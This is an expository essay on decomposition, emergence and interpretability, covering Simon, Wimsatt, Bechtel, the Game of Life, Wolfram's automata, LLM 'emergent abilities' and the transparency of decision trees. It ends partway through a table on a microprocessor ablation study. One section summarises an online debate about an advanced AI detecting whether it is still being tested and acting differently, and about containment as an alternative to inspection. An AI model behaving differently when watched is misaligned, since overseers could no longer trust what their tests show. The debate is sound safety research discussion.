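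The formula measures this error. Removing A alone reduces *v* by *v*(AB) − *v*(B), and removing B alone reduces it by *v*(AB) − *v*(A). The sum of these losses, minus the loss from removing both parts together, is *I*. For the backup pumps, this is 0 − 1 = −1. If removing one part changes nothing, that therefore shows only that the system can work without that part while all the others are working. Researchers have found similar backup behaviour in trained neural networks.

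Povich and Craver raise the same difficulty for Craver's earlier test of whether something is a working part of a mechanism. An investigator changes the part and checks whether the whole responds, then changes what the whole is doing and checks whether the part responds. Passing both checks is good evidence, but a real part can fail either one. A redundant part may have no effect when someone changes it alone, and the walls around an engine's pistons do not change while the engine runs.

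Testing pairs works for two pumps but not for three, if any one of them can supply the building. Removing any two would change nothing, so the technician would have to remove all three to discover what they do. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10^30 combinations in all. No one can test them all, so ablation studies of large systems rely on an assumption like Simon's empty world, in which most interactions are small enough to ignore.

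A system can have a nonzero interaction without being complex. A plumber with a diagram of the pipes can see that the pumps back each other up and work out the interaction of −1 without removing anything. The technician went wrong by studying the parts without knowing the fixed relations between them.

### When the whole is only a sum

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, asked what a system would have to be like for its parts to explain it by simple addition. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, set out four conditions, and he developed them in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006). A property of a whole is aggregative if it meets all four:

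- **Rearrangement.** The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property, not its character.
- **Regrouping.** The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and reassembles the parts in different groups.
- **No cooperation or inhibition.** The parts do not strengthen or weaken one another's contribution to the property.

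Mass meets all four conditions. A heap of bricks, for example, weighs the same in any arrangement. Volume does not meet them all, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the last condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. Wimsatt found very few properties that meet all the conditions however one divides the system, and the clear cases are conserved quantities, such as energy and electric charge.

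Wimsatt's main example is a chain of amplifiers, each multiplying the strength of a signal. If one doubles the signal and the next multiplies it by five, the total gain is ten in either order. If *v* is the gain, which is 1 when no amplifier is present, the interaction effect is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4. But engineers usually measure gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which gains add, and on that scale the interaction is zero. Wimsatt counted the ideal chain as aggregative for this reason. Whether two parts interact can therefore depend on how an investigator measures performance.

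A real amplifier, however, has a maximum output. Suppose the doubling amplifier can't put out more than 10 volts, and the input is 4 volts. If the doubling amplifier comes first, it produces 8 volts and the other raises this to 40. In the opposite order, the other amplifier produces 20 volts, but the doubling amplifier can put out only 10. The order now matters, though it wouldn't with an input of 1 volt. Wimsatt warned that scientists often show that parts simply add up under special conditions and later forget the conditions.

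A system that fails these tests may still be explained by its parts. An electronic oscillator contains a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, none of which oscillates alone, yet engineers can calculate its frequency from the values of the components and how they are connected. The biologist Richard Levins, whose work Wimsatt was building on, distinguished three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as a circuit, the arrangement matters, but an engineer can still learn everything relevant about each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to identify them.

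Levins's composed systems are close to what Cilliers called complicated. A trained neural network resembles an evolved system in at least one respect, because training adjusts all its weights together. Wimsatt advised trying several ways of dividing a difficult system, since a property may meet the four conditions for one set of parts and fail them for another. The divisions that come closest to meeting the conditions provide good candidates for the real parts.

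### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists find the parts of a system that nobody designed. They identified two assumptions. The first, decomposition, is that a system's overall activity results from several simpler tasks. The second, localization, is that particular components carry out those tasks. Bechtel explained in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that these are rules of thumb that may prove false in a given case. Researchers proceed as if they were true because doing so leads to experiments.

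The study of fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol, shows how such experiments work. Biochemists proposed a series of simpler reactions that could lead from sugar to alcohol, then looked for evidence that these reactions happen in living cells. If a proposed intermediate substance was real, normal cells should contain traces of it, and it should build up when researchers blocked the enzyme that used it. Biochemists could thus show that something in the cell carried out a particular step, even if they had not yet identified the enzyme responsible.

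Explanations of this kind often develop in stages, which *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates with language. Scientists often begin with direct localization, which assigns a whole activity to one component. In 1861, for example, the French surgeon Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. Later evidence usually shows that this is too simple, and researchers move on to complex localization, in which several components each do part of the job. Carl Wernicke took this step in 1874 by assigning different language tasks to different areas. At this stage, researchers still tend to assume that the components work in sequence. When they discover feedback between the components, they arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson called an integrated system.

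Fermentation turned out to be an integrated system, although textbooks draw it as a line of reactions. Some steps produce substances that others consume, so the steps depend on one another in both directions. One of these substances is ADP, which cells produce when they use energy. Fermentation needs ADP, so it continues while the cell is using energy and stops when the cell has as much energy as it can use. Biochemists still explain fermentation by saying what each reaction contributes.

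The visual system is more interconnected. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen described 32 visual regions in the brain of the macaque monkey, with roughly 300 connections between them, about a third of those possible. Most of the connections run in both directions. Even so, different regions specialise in colour, shape or movement. Bechtel concluded that components need only be independent enough for researchers to say what each one does, and that they can be this independent while strongly influencing one another.

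Specialisation can also develop without a designer. Bechtel described an experiment, also from 1991, in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto gave several small neural networks two tasks, identifying a letter and locating it. Another network selected which of them would respond. During training, one network came to handle location and another identification, although the researchers had not assigned either task to a particular network.

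Evidence for separate components can be misleading, however. Neuropsychologists put great weight on double dissociations, in which one patient has lost ability X but kept Y, while another has lost Y but kept X. A double dissociation can occur without a separate pathway for each ability. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues produced one by damaging a single artificial network in different ways. Bechtel accepted that a double dissociation does not prove that two pathways are completely separate. He thought it still showed that different parts of the network were doing different work, because otherwise damage in different places could not have different effects.

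### Whether feedback defeats explanation by parts

Some philosophers think that when the parts of a system are linked by feedback, they make no separate contributions to its behaviour. Their favourite example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, to which Watt attached two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

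In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor as a model for the mind. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again, using a separate module for each step. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arm angle and the engine speed are, in a description by van Gelder that Bechtel quotes, "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". Van Gelder concluded that such systems must be described with the mathematics of continuous change, and he thought the mind might be one of them.

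Bechtel agreed that the governor's parts do not match the computer's steps but argued that it still has parts. The valve controls the steam that drives the flywheel, the spindle and arms turn the flywheel's speed into an angle, and the linkage turns the angle into a valve opening. Each works on a different physical principle, and anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would go through them one by one. Bechtel used the example to warn brain researchers that the tasks a person would list by thinking about the job may not be the tasks the parts perform.

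The mathematics that van Gelder favoured supports Bechtel on this point. If *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical and *ω* is the engine's speed, the arms obey

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

where *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* measures friction. The first term describes the outward swing, the second the pull of gravity and the third the friction at the hinges. The equation treats *ω* as a fixed number, as if a mechanic had disconnected the valve and turned the spindle at a constant speed. When the arms come to rest, cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). With arms 30 centimetres long, that gives an angle of 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 58 degrees at 75. The mechanic can check these figures on a bench, with no engine and no feedback.

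A second equation describes how the engine's speed responds to the valve, and in this equation *ω* changes. *Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition* (2022) argues that philosophers had neglected a key aspect of dynamical models, and treating *ω* in these two ways is an example of it. Joining the two equations shows whether the engine will settle at a steady speed or keep surging and slowing. A mechanic could not find this by inspecting the arms and the engine in turn, because neither has that property separately. But it follows from what the mechanic learned about each on the bench, together with how they are connected. So feedback makes the parts harder to put back together, but in this case they can still be studied separately.

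In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, however, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that research on large-scale brain systems contains explanations in which both localization and decomposition fail. Zednik (2011) points out that the equations in such explanations do not settle the matter, since some researchers use them to state general laws and others to describe how a mechanism works.

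White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on the chemical pathways in cells, argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstated the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause. White offers a better test than the presence of feedback, which is whether each part obeys the same causal laws inside the system as in isolation. The governor passes because its arms follow the same equation on the bench and on the engine. An enzyme may fail if it behaves differently in a crowded cell than in a test tube. White concludes that the laws governing biochemical pathways depend heavily on context, so biochemists may often be unjustified in explaining a pathway from its isolated parts, though for a different reason than Bechtel and Richardson gave.

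### Links that cut across the hierarchy

Cilliers admired Simon's *The architecture of complexity* and wrote an introduction to a reprint of it. He thought complexity researchers had been wrong to neglect hierarchy, because a system without structure could not be complex. But he objected that real systems are not nested as neatly as Russian dolls. They also have links that cut across the hierarchy, and Simon had hoped these would matter less than the links within it. Cilliers called this "a little optimistic". The cross-cutting links are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He suggested thinking of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

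A small change to the two-room building shows why nonlinearity matters. Suppose room A has a powerful heater, and a sensor in cubicle B2 switches it on permanently if the temperature there ever falls below 9 degrees. In the earlier example, B2 starts at 10 degrees and only gets warmer, so the heater never comes on and every measurement fits Simon's two propositions. If B2 starts at 8 degrees instead, the heater comes on immediately. Room A is then no longer independent of room B, even in the short run, and room B's average temperature is no longer enough to predict what will happen, because the heater responds to the temperature in B2 alone.

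In Simon's matrix, a weak link stays weak whatever the temperatures are. The sensor's link has no effect in most conditions and a very large one in the rest, so its importance can't be judged by measuring it under ordinary conditions. Simon's mathematics still applies to systems whose matrix stays nearly decomposable, but links like this make it harder to know that a particular system is one of them. An electrician with a wiring diagram would notice the sensor at once, but someone studying a brain or a trained network has no diagram that labels such links by what they do, and may have to put the system into unusual states to find them.

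## Emergence: when the parts are known and the behaviour still surprises

Even a complete diagram of a system doesn't always reveal what the system will do. The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented in about 1970, shows this with very simple parts. It is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and nobody intervenes after choosing the starting pattern. Time advances in steps, and the number of live cells among a cell's eight neighbours determines its next state:

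- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and dies otherwise.

Computer scientists call a grid of cells that all follow one local rule a cellular automaton.

### A pattern that no rule mentions

This table follows five live cells, in black, through four steps.

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
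|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

Anyone can check the steps by counting neighbours. In the first step, the cells at the top and the lower left die because each has only one live neighbour, and two dead cells with exactly three live neighbours come alive. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one to the right, and the cycle begins again.

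Players call this pattern a glider. Cells only switch on and off where they are, and Conway's rule includes nothing about gliders or movement. Yet someone who knows about gliders can predict, without working out the steps in between, that on an otherwise empty grid this one will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 cells further right after 4,000 steps.

### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses the Game of Life to make the idea of emergence precise. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts and the conditions acting on them, but only by simulating the system step by step. One example is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that spreads out irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it stops growing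 after 1,103 steps.

The path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent by this definition, because a shortcut exists for calculating it. But if someone scatters live cells at random, they can usually find out whether a glider will soon appear only by watching. In one of Bedau's two examples, a glider was forming by step 26, while in the other none had appeared by step 115. An observer who watches many random grids can measure how often gliders appear, and so discover a law about the Game of Life that nobody has derived from its rule.

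By Bedau's definition, even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps to predict a weakly emergent state, so the need for simulation does not come from human ignorance or slowness. He knew of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, though he thought the evidence was good. There is a proof, however, that no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. It relies on the fact that suitable arrangements of gliders and other patterns can carry out any computation.

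Bedau accepted that his definition also covers states nobody would find interesting, such as whether 50 arbitrarily chosen cells are all alive at step 900. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the requirement that the large-scale state be compressible, which means roughly that a description much shorter than a list of all the cells can capture it.

Strong emergence is a bolder idea. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. Gliders don't qualify, because they follow from Conway's rule. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. If so, nature must have further basic laws that connect brain states with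 experience. Many philosophers reject this argument. Bedau criticised a related idea, that a whole can have powers over its parts that do not come from the parts. He called it "uncomfortably like magic" and found no thriving research that used it.

A neural network's outputs are not strongly emergent, because anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate them. The network's behaviour can be emergent only in a weaker sense.

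### Anderson's "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson thought that knowing the basic laws leaves most of the work of science undone. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He thought that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, so that chemistry is not just applied physics and psychology is not just applied biology.

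His main evidence was broken symmetry, which he introduced with ammonia. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The relevant laws of physics favour neither side of the base, and the nitrogen atom passes through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism has about 40 atoms, always spirals in the same direction and never inverts. The laws are equally symmetrical in all these cases, but the larger molecules no longer show that symmetry.

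Physicists explained superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry electricity without resistance, about 30 years after they had all the necessary laws, because they were missing an idea about how huge numbers of electrons behave together. Anderson therefore expected that analysing a whole into its parts would often explain it, but that predicting the whole from the parts would be "all but impossible". In *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), he called a new symmetry of this kind an "emergent property".

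Anderson and Bedau were describing different obstacles. Enough computing power can overcome Bedau's, but not Anderson's. A perfect simulation of every electron in a superconductor would reproduce the current, but physicists would still need the right concepts to explain why there was no resistance.

### Computational irreducibility and its limits

Astronomers can calculate where an idealized planet will be in a million years without following it through every orbit. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls such processes computationally reducible. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. An irreducible process is hard to predict even for someone who knows its rule and starting state exactly, unlike the double pendulum, where the difficulty comes from measurement errors.

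Wolfram studied cellular automata even simpler than Conway's. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight on-off combinations, and a rule specifies an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram suspected that most of the rules that behave in complicated ways are irreducible.

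In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such systems become predictable when an observer ignores the details. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some information about each block, and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks from that information alone. They found one for 240 of the 256 original rules.

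Rule 146 shows how this works. It turns a cell on in only three cases: when the cell and both its neighbours are on, when only its left neighbour is on, and when only its right neighbour is on. The resulting pattern looks random, but three adjacent cells can be on only if five adjacent cells were on one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine three steps earlier. If an observer divides the row into blocks of three and calls a block full when all its cells are on, a block will be full three steps later only if it and both its neighbours are full now. A solid run of 300 cells therefore loses one cell at each end in every step and is gone after 150 steps, whatever surrounds it. The observer can predict this without being able to predict the detailed pattern around the run.

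However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible because it can carry out any computation, but the simple prediction Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial: the sequence off-on-off-on-off never appears after the start. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. An irreducible system may therefore still allow useful predictions, but a coarse description may not answer the question someone wants to ask.

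It can also be hard to derive a good coarse description from the rule for the parts. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the cells in the Game of Life are alive, and that each cell's neighbours are alive or dead independently of one another. Conway's rule then gives the fraction alive at the next step:

*p*′ = 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*)

Starting from 40% live cells, this formula settles at about 37%. In simulations, a large random grid with the same start ends up at about 3%. The formula fails because live cells form clusters, so their neighbours are not independent. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found the same kind of gap. Simple models of large-scale behaviour in the Game of Life predicted well after he fitted them to simulations, but a model built from the small-scale rule did not.

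### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who call a behaviour emergent may mean that nobody could predict it, that nobody can explain it even after seeing it, or that no single part is responsible for it. Chalmers separated similar meanings in notes he wrote as a student in 1990. He pointed out that even a filing cabinet has properties that none of its parts has, so people must mean more than that by the word.

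Four examples show that none of the three implies either of the others.

| Example | Unpredictable in advance | Unexplained afterwards | No single part responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car stops because a fuse blows | Yes | No | No |
| An electronic oscillator produces a steady tone | No | No | Yes |
| Cold mercury loses its electrical resistance, as seen in 1930 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A radioactive atom decays at a particular moment | Yes | Yes | No |

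A driver may not expect a fuse to blow, but a mechanic can explain the breakdown and point to the part. Before engineers build an oscillator, they can calculate its tone. By 1930, physicists could reliably predict that mercury would lose its electrical resistance when cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero, but they couldn't explain why. According to standard quantum theory, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom decays, even though the decay happens in that one atom.

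The R pentomino is a fifth combination. Nobody could predict its fate without running it, and no single cell is responsible, but an observer can trace every later cell back to the original five. Bedau noted that such a trace may still be too long and full of accidental detail to give much understanding. Calling a neural network's behaviour emergent because it surprised its developers therefore does not show that the behaviour is inexplicable or has no identifiable source in the network.

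### An argument against close inspection of AI

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online in 2022, moves from unpredictability to a conclusion about what inspection can achieve. Commenters call its author Peter. The essay's argument has five premises:

1. Living things are probably the best comparison for large neural networks. Evolution and training are both simple processes that produce intricate structure.
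2. Living systems are often computationally irreducible in combination with their surroundings. Peter relied here on the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who gave three reasons. Nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, communities of species are complex, and they can enter states that have never occurred before.
3. The same reasons probably apply to a very advanced AI and its environment, which may include other AI agents.
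4. The most efficient way to predict an irreducible system in detail is to run it in exactly the environment where it will operate. Data about its internal workings do not provide a shortcut.
5. Simplified models can make reliable predictions about such a system, but only about a narrow range of questions.

Peter concluded that studying an advanced AI's circuits was unlikely to show how it would behave in new situations, at least in the time available. He preferred tests under strict containment and simple precautions, such as limiting what the AI can do. As a warning, he cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons upwards, which in his view failed because brains are irreducible.

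A commenter called Erik agreed that nobody could predict every action of an advanced AI without running it, but replied that safety researchers don't need to. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win, though nobody can predict its moves. Researchers might similarly find that an AI was checking whether it was still in a test and behaving differently depending on the answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results support Erik's reply in principle, though they don't show that a question such as "Is this AI deceptive?" is easy to answer.

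Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument proves too much, because people are at least as complex as any AI, yet others predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Peter agreed, and said he had mainly meant that it is hard to identify a person's intentions by examining their brain. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard the research is, and it doesn't follow from irreducibility.

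Peter defended this claim with an example from biology. Evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a direct desire for offspring, and contraception later let people satisfy that drive without having children. Biologists learned this almost entirely by observing behaviour, and they still know little about which genes produce the drive. Peter expected deceptive intent to be equally hard to find inside a network, and said that any model of it would be guaranteed to hold only in environments where researchers had tested it. A commenter replied that almost no science offers such guarantees, and that predictions in new conditions are weak in ecology but strong in chemistry. The commenter also thought that systems are reducible to different degrees, which the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" hide.

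The comparison with brains also drew criticism. Beren, a neuroscientist, pointed out that researchers know a network's exact structure, training method and training data. They can read every activation, change any value precisely and repeat an experiment on identical copies. Beren also thought bad management might explain the Human Brain Project's failure. Another commenter, Esben, added that interpretability researchers mostly study features, which are larger units than single neurons. Peter replied that he expected some progress, but slowly.

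Premise 4 is also weak as an argument for testing. Calculating a single output of a network takes a fixed and fairly small amount of arithmetic, so the amount of computation is seldom the problem. But as Erik pointed out, a test for deception must either give the AI a real chance to do harm or fool it into thinking it has one. Inspection would be useful because it might avoid having to do either.

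Peter's case is strongest on the environment. One commenter argued that an AI's interactions with the world could cause harm over a long time, and that nobody could detect this from the AI's internal workings alone. This limits what inspection can achieve even if researchers understand the network perfectly. Wolfram falls between the two sides. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" in which shortcuts exist. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he expects to find limited pockets in trained networks, but no general account of what the networks do.

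### Sudden abilities in language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave "emergence" yet another meaning. They applied it to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed. One ability described as emergent was adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

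In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the way researchers measured success had produced some of these jumps. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*³. On this assumption, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The sudden jump disappears when progress is measured by digit accuracy, which rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by about 13 points per doubling after that.

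Real errors aren't independent, so this calculation only shows how a measure can create a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement for some abilities with more gradual measures, and other researchers questioned how generally this holds. An all-or-nothing measure can also be the right one. For example, a bookkeeper can't use a total with one wrong digit. The reply therefore weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted the improvement more than it weakens the claim that large models became useful quite suddenly.

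Another proposed explanation was that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions after further training. These explanations all concerned models that are now long out of date. Whichever side was right, a graph of test scores against model size does not show what changed inside the network.

### What emergence should require of a language model

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should stop using "emergent" for abilities that are merely sudden or surprising. They point out that in physics, emergence means that a system has reorganised in a way that allows a new, shorter description. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and other bulk properties, without following its molecules. Krakauer and colleagues would therefore call a language model's ability emergent only if it depended on similar large-scale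 variables inside the network that let researchers predict its behaviour without tracking individual weights and activations.

This is compatible with Bedau's definition, even though he associated emergence with having no shortcut and Krakauer and colleagues associate it with having one. Bedau was describing how hard it is to derive large-scale behaviour from the parts, while they are describing how easy it is to predict that behaviour once someone has found the right large-scale variables.

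They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- **Scaling.** Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- **Compression.** The system forms a condensed internal representation and uses it to work better.
- **Novel bases.** The system develops a small set of elements, like an alphabet, from which it can build many representations.
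- **Generalization.** What the system acquires for one task helps it with different tasks.

They also distinguish order that arises from simple parts from order absorbed from a complex environment. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although its atoms are simple and nobody designed them to do this. Language models, like brains and economies, absorb much of their structure from a complex environment. Training on a vast amount of human writing may program an ability into a model piece by piece. The ability could still appear suddenly, just as an ordinary program may fail until a programmer adds the last missing piece.

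Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a wide range of problems economically with a few adaptable ideas. By this standard, even a long list of solved problems would not show that a model is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the model solves them.

Krakauer and colleagues apply the same test to claims about what happens inside networks. As some networks grow, their error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this pattern as emergence, because it also occurs in ordinary statistical regression. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the peak in an image network's error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of its weights, which suggests that the network had reorganised.

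Krakauer and colleagues' most discussed example is OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. This looks like the kind of compression that Krakauer and colleagues require, but they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves. Another study concluded that the supposed board was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make any accurate description of it much longer.

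## What looking inside a machine can and cannot reveal

Systems other than neural networks can also be opaque to someone who has a full description of them. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) quotes a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the elements someone has to know about to understand the process. Opacity in this sense depends on the person. For example, a computer chip is opaque to most of its users but not to its designers.

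Writers on AI do not always use "opacity" this way. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* points out that it can mean either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people dealing with it. Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* argues that a model has some complexity that neither greater skill nor a different descriptive language can remove. Teaching people can help when opacity comes from a lack of training, but opacity that comes from this kind of complexity requires a change to the model.

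Humphreys's definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) argues that single neurons are often the wrong choice for neural networks, because what a neuron does in isolation doesn't show how it contributes to the network's behaviour.

Humphreys thought a computation would stop being opaque if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. Creel disagrees. Checking a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result.

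### One decision tree at two sizes

A decision tree is a chart of questions. A person starts at the top and follows the branch for each answer until they reach an outcome. Each question and each outcome is a node. A bank might use this tree, which has seven nodes, to decide on loans:

- Does the applicant earn more than 30,000 a year?
  - If so, do they owe more than 20,000? The bank refuses those who do and lends to those who don't.
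  - If not, have they held the same job for five years? The bank lends to those who have and refuses those who haven't.

Now suppose a computer program uses the bank's records to build a tree with about 100,000 nodes, half of them questions and half outcomes. If the tree is balanced, no applicant's path contains more than 16 questions, so a clerk can trace any decision in a few minutes. Reading the whole tree at five seconds a node would take about 140 hours, and afterward the clerk would probably still be unable to say what kind of person gets a loan.

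Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and Creel distinguishes three others. The two trees differ in only some of these kinds of transparency.

| Kind of transparency | What a person must be able to do | 7 nodes | About 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time | Yes | One path at a time, but not the whole |
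| Decomposability (Lipton) | Give each input, value and calculation an intuitive meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Understand the procedure that produced the model | Yes, if the procedure is simple | Yes, if the procedure is simple |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | State the general rules that turn inputs into outputs | Yes | No |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Understand how the program's code carries out those rules | Yes | Only for the code that follows the branches |
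| Run transparency (Creel) | Know what happened in one particular run, including the data and the hardware | Only with records of the run | Only with records of the run |

Lipton's decomposability requires each part to make sense to a person, while Simon's concerns how independently the parts behave.

Run transparency does not depend on the size of the tree. If a clerk types an applicant's monthly pay into the box for annual pay, the bank may refuse the loan, and studying the tree will not explain why. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the data by flipping single bits in the electronics.

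Under the small tree, someone who earns 29,000, owes 25,000 and has held the same job for years will get a loan, but the bank will refuse them if their pay rises to 31,000. A careful reader can spot this odd reversal. The large tree may contain thousands of them, and tracing one applicant's path cannot reveal them, because finding a reversal requires comparing two paths. The tree's 50,000 outcomes make about 1.25 billion pairs. A computer could check them all, but only if somebody first thought to look for reversals.

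A large decision tree is merely complicated, since its nodes and their fixed relations determine everything it does, but it is still opaque. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want trees that people can follow therefore limit the trees' depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. For example, a limit of four questions per path allows at most 31 nodes.

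A large decision tree may still have a short description. Suppose the bank's past decisions followed the rule "lend if income is more than twice the debts". Each question in the tree compares a single quantity with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate this rule with many small steps. Someone reading the nodes would see thousands of seemingly arbitrary thresholds, but if they guessed the rule, they could write it in one line and test it against the tree.

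### From a broken radio to a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that the music stops without a long metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios play without it but need a graphite object. The two camps would argue until someone discovered a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

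Lazebnik thought this research would help fix the radio if a part had visibly burnt out, but not if several parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks normal and has normal connections. He argued that a trained repairman could fix it because electronics has a standard, quantitative language that lets engineers recognise a module such as an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device.

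Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned this thought experiment into a real experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, a nearly identical version of which ran Atari's home game console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors, each of which acts as a tiny switch, were connected. From this wiring the team built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

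Neuroscientists study what an animal's brain does during a behaviour, so Jonas and Kording used three video games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Their simulation of the chip was too slow for anyone to play the games, so it only started each one and ran it for ten simulated seconds.

The first experiment that changed the chip was an ablation study. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, which is more like jamming a switch than removing it. They then checked whether each game still drew its first image.

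| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
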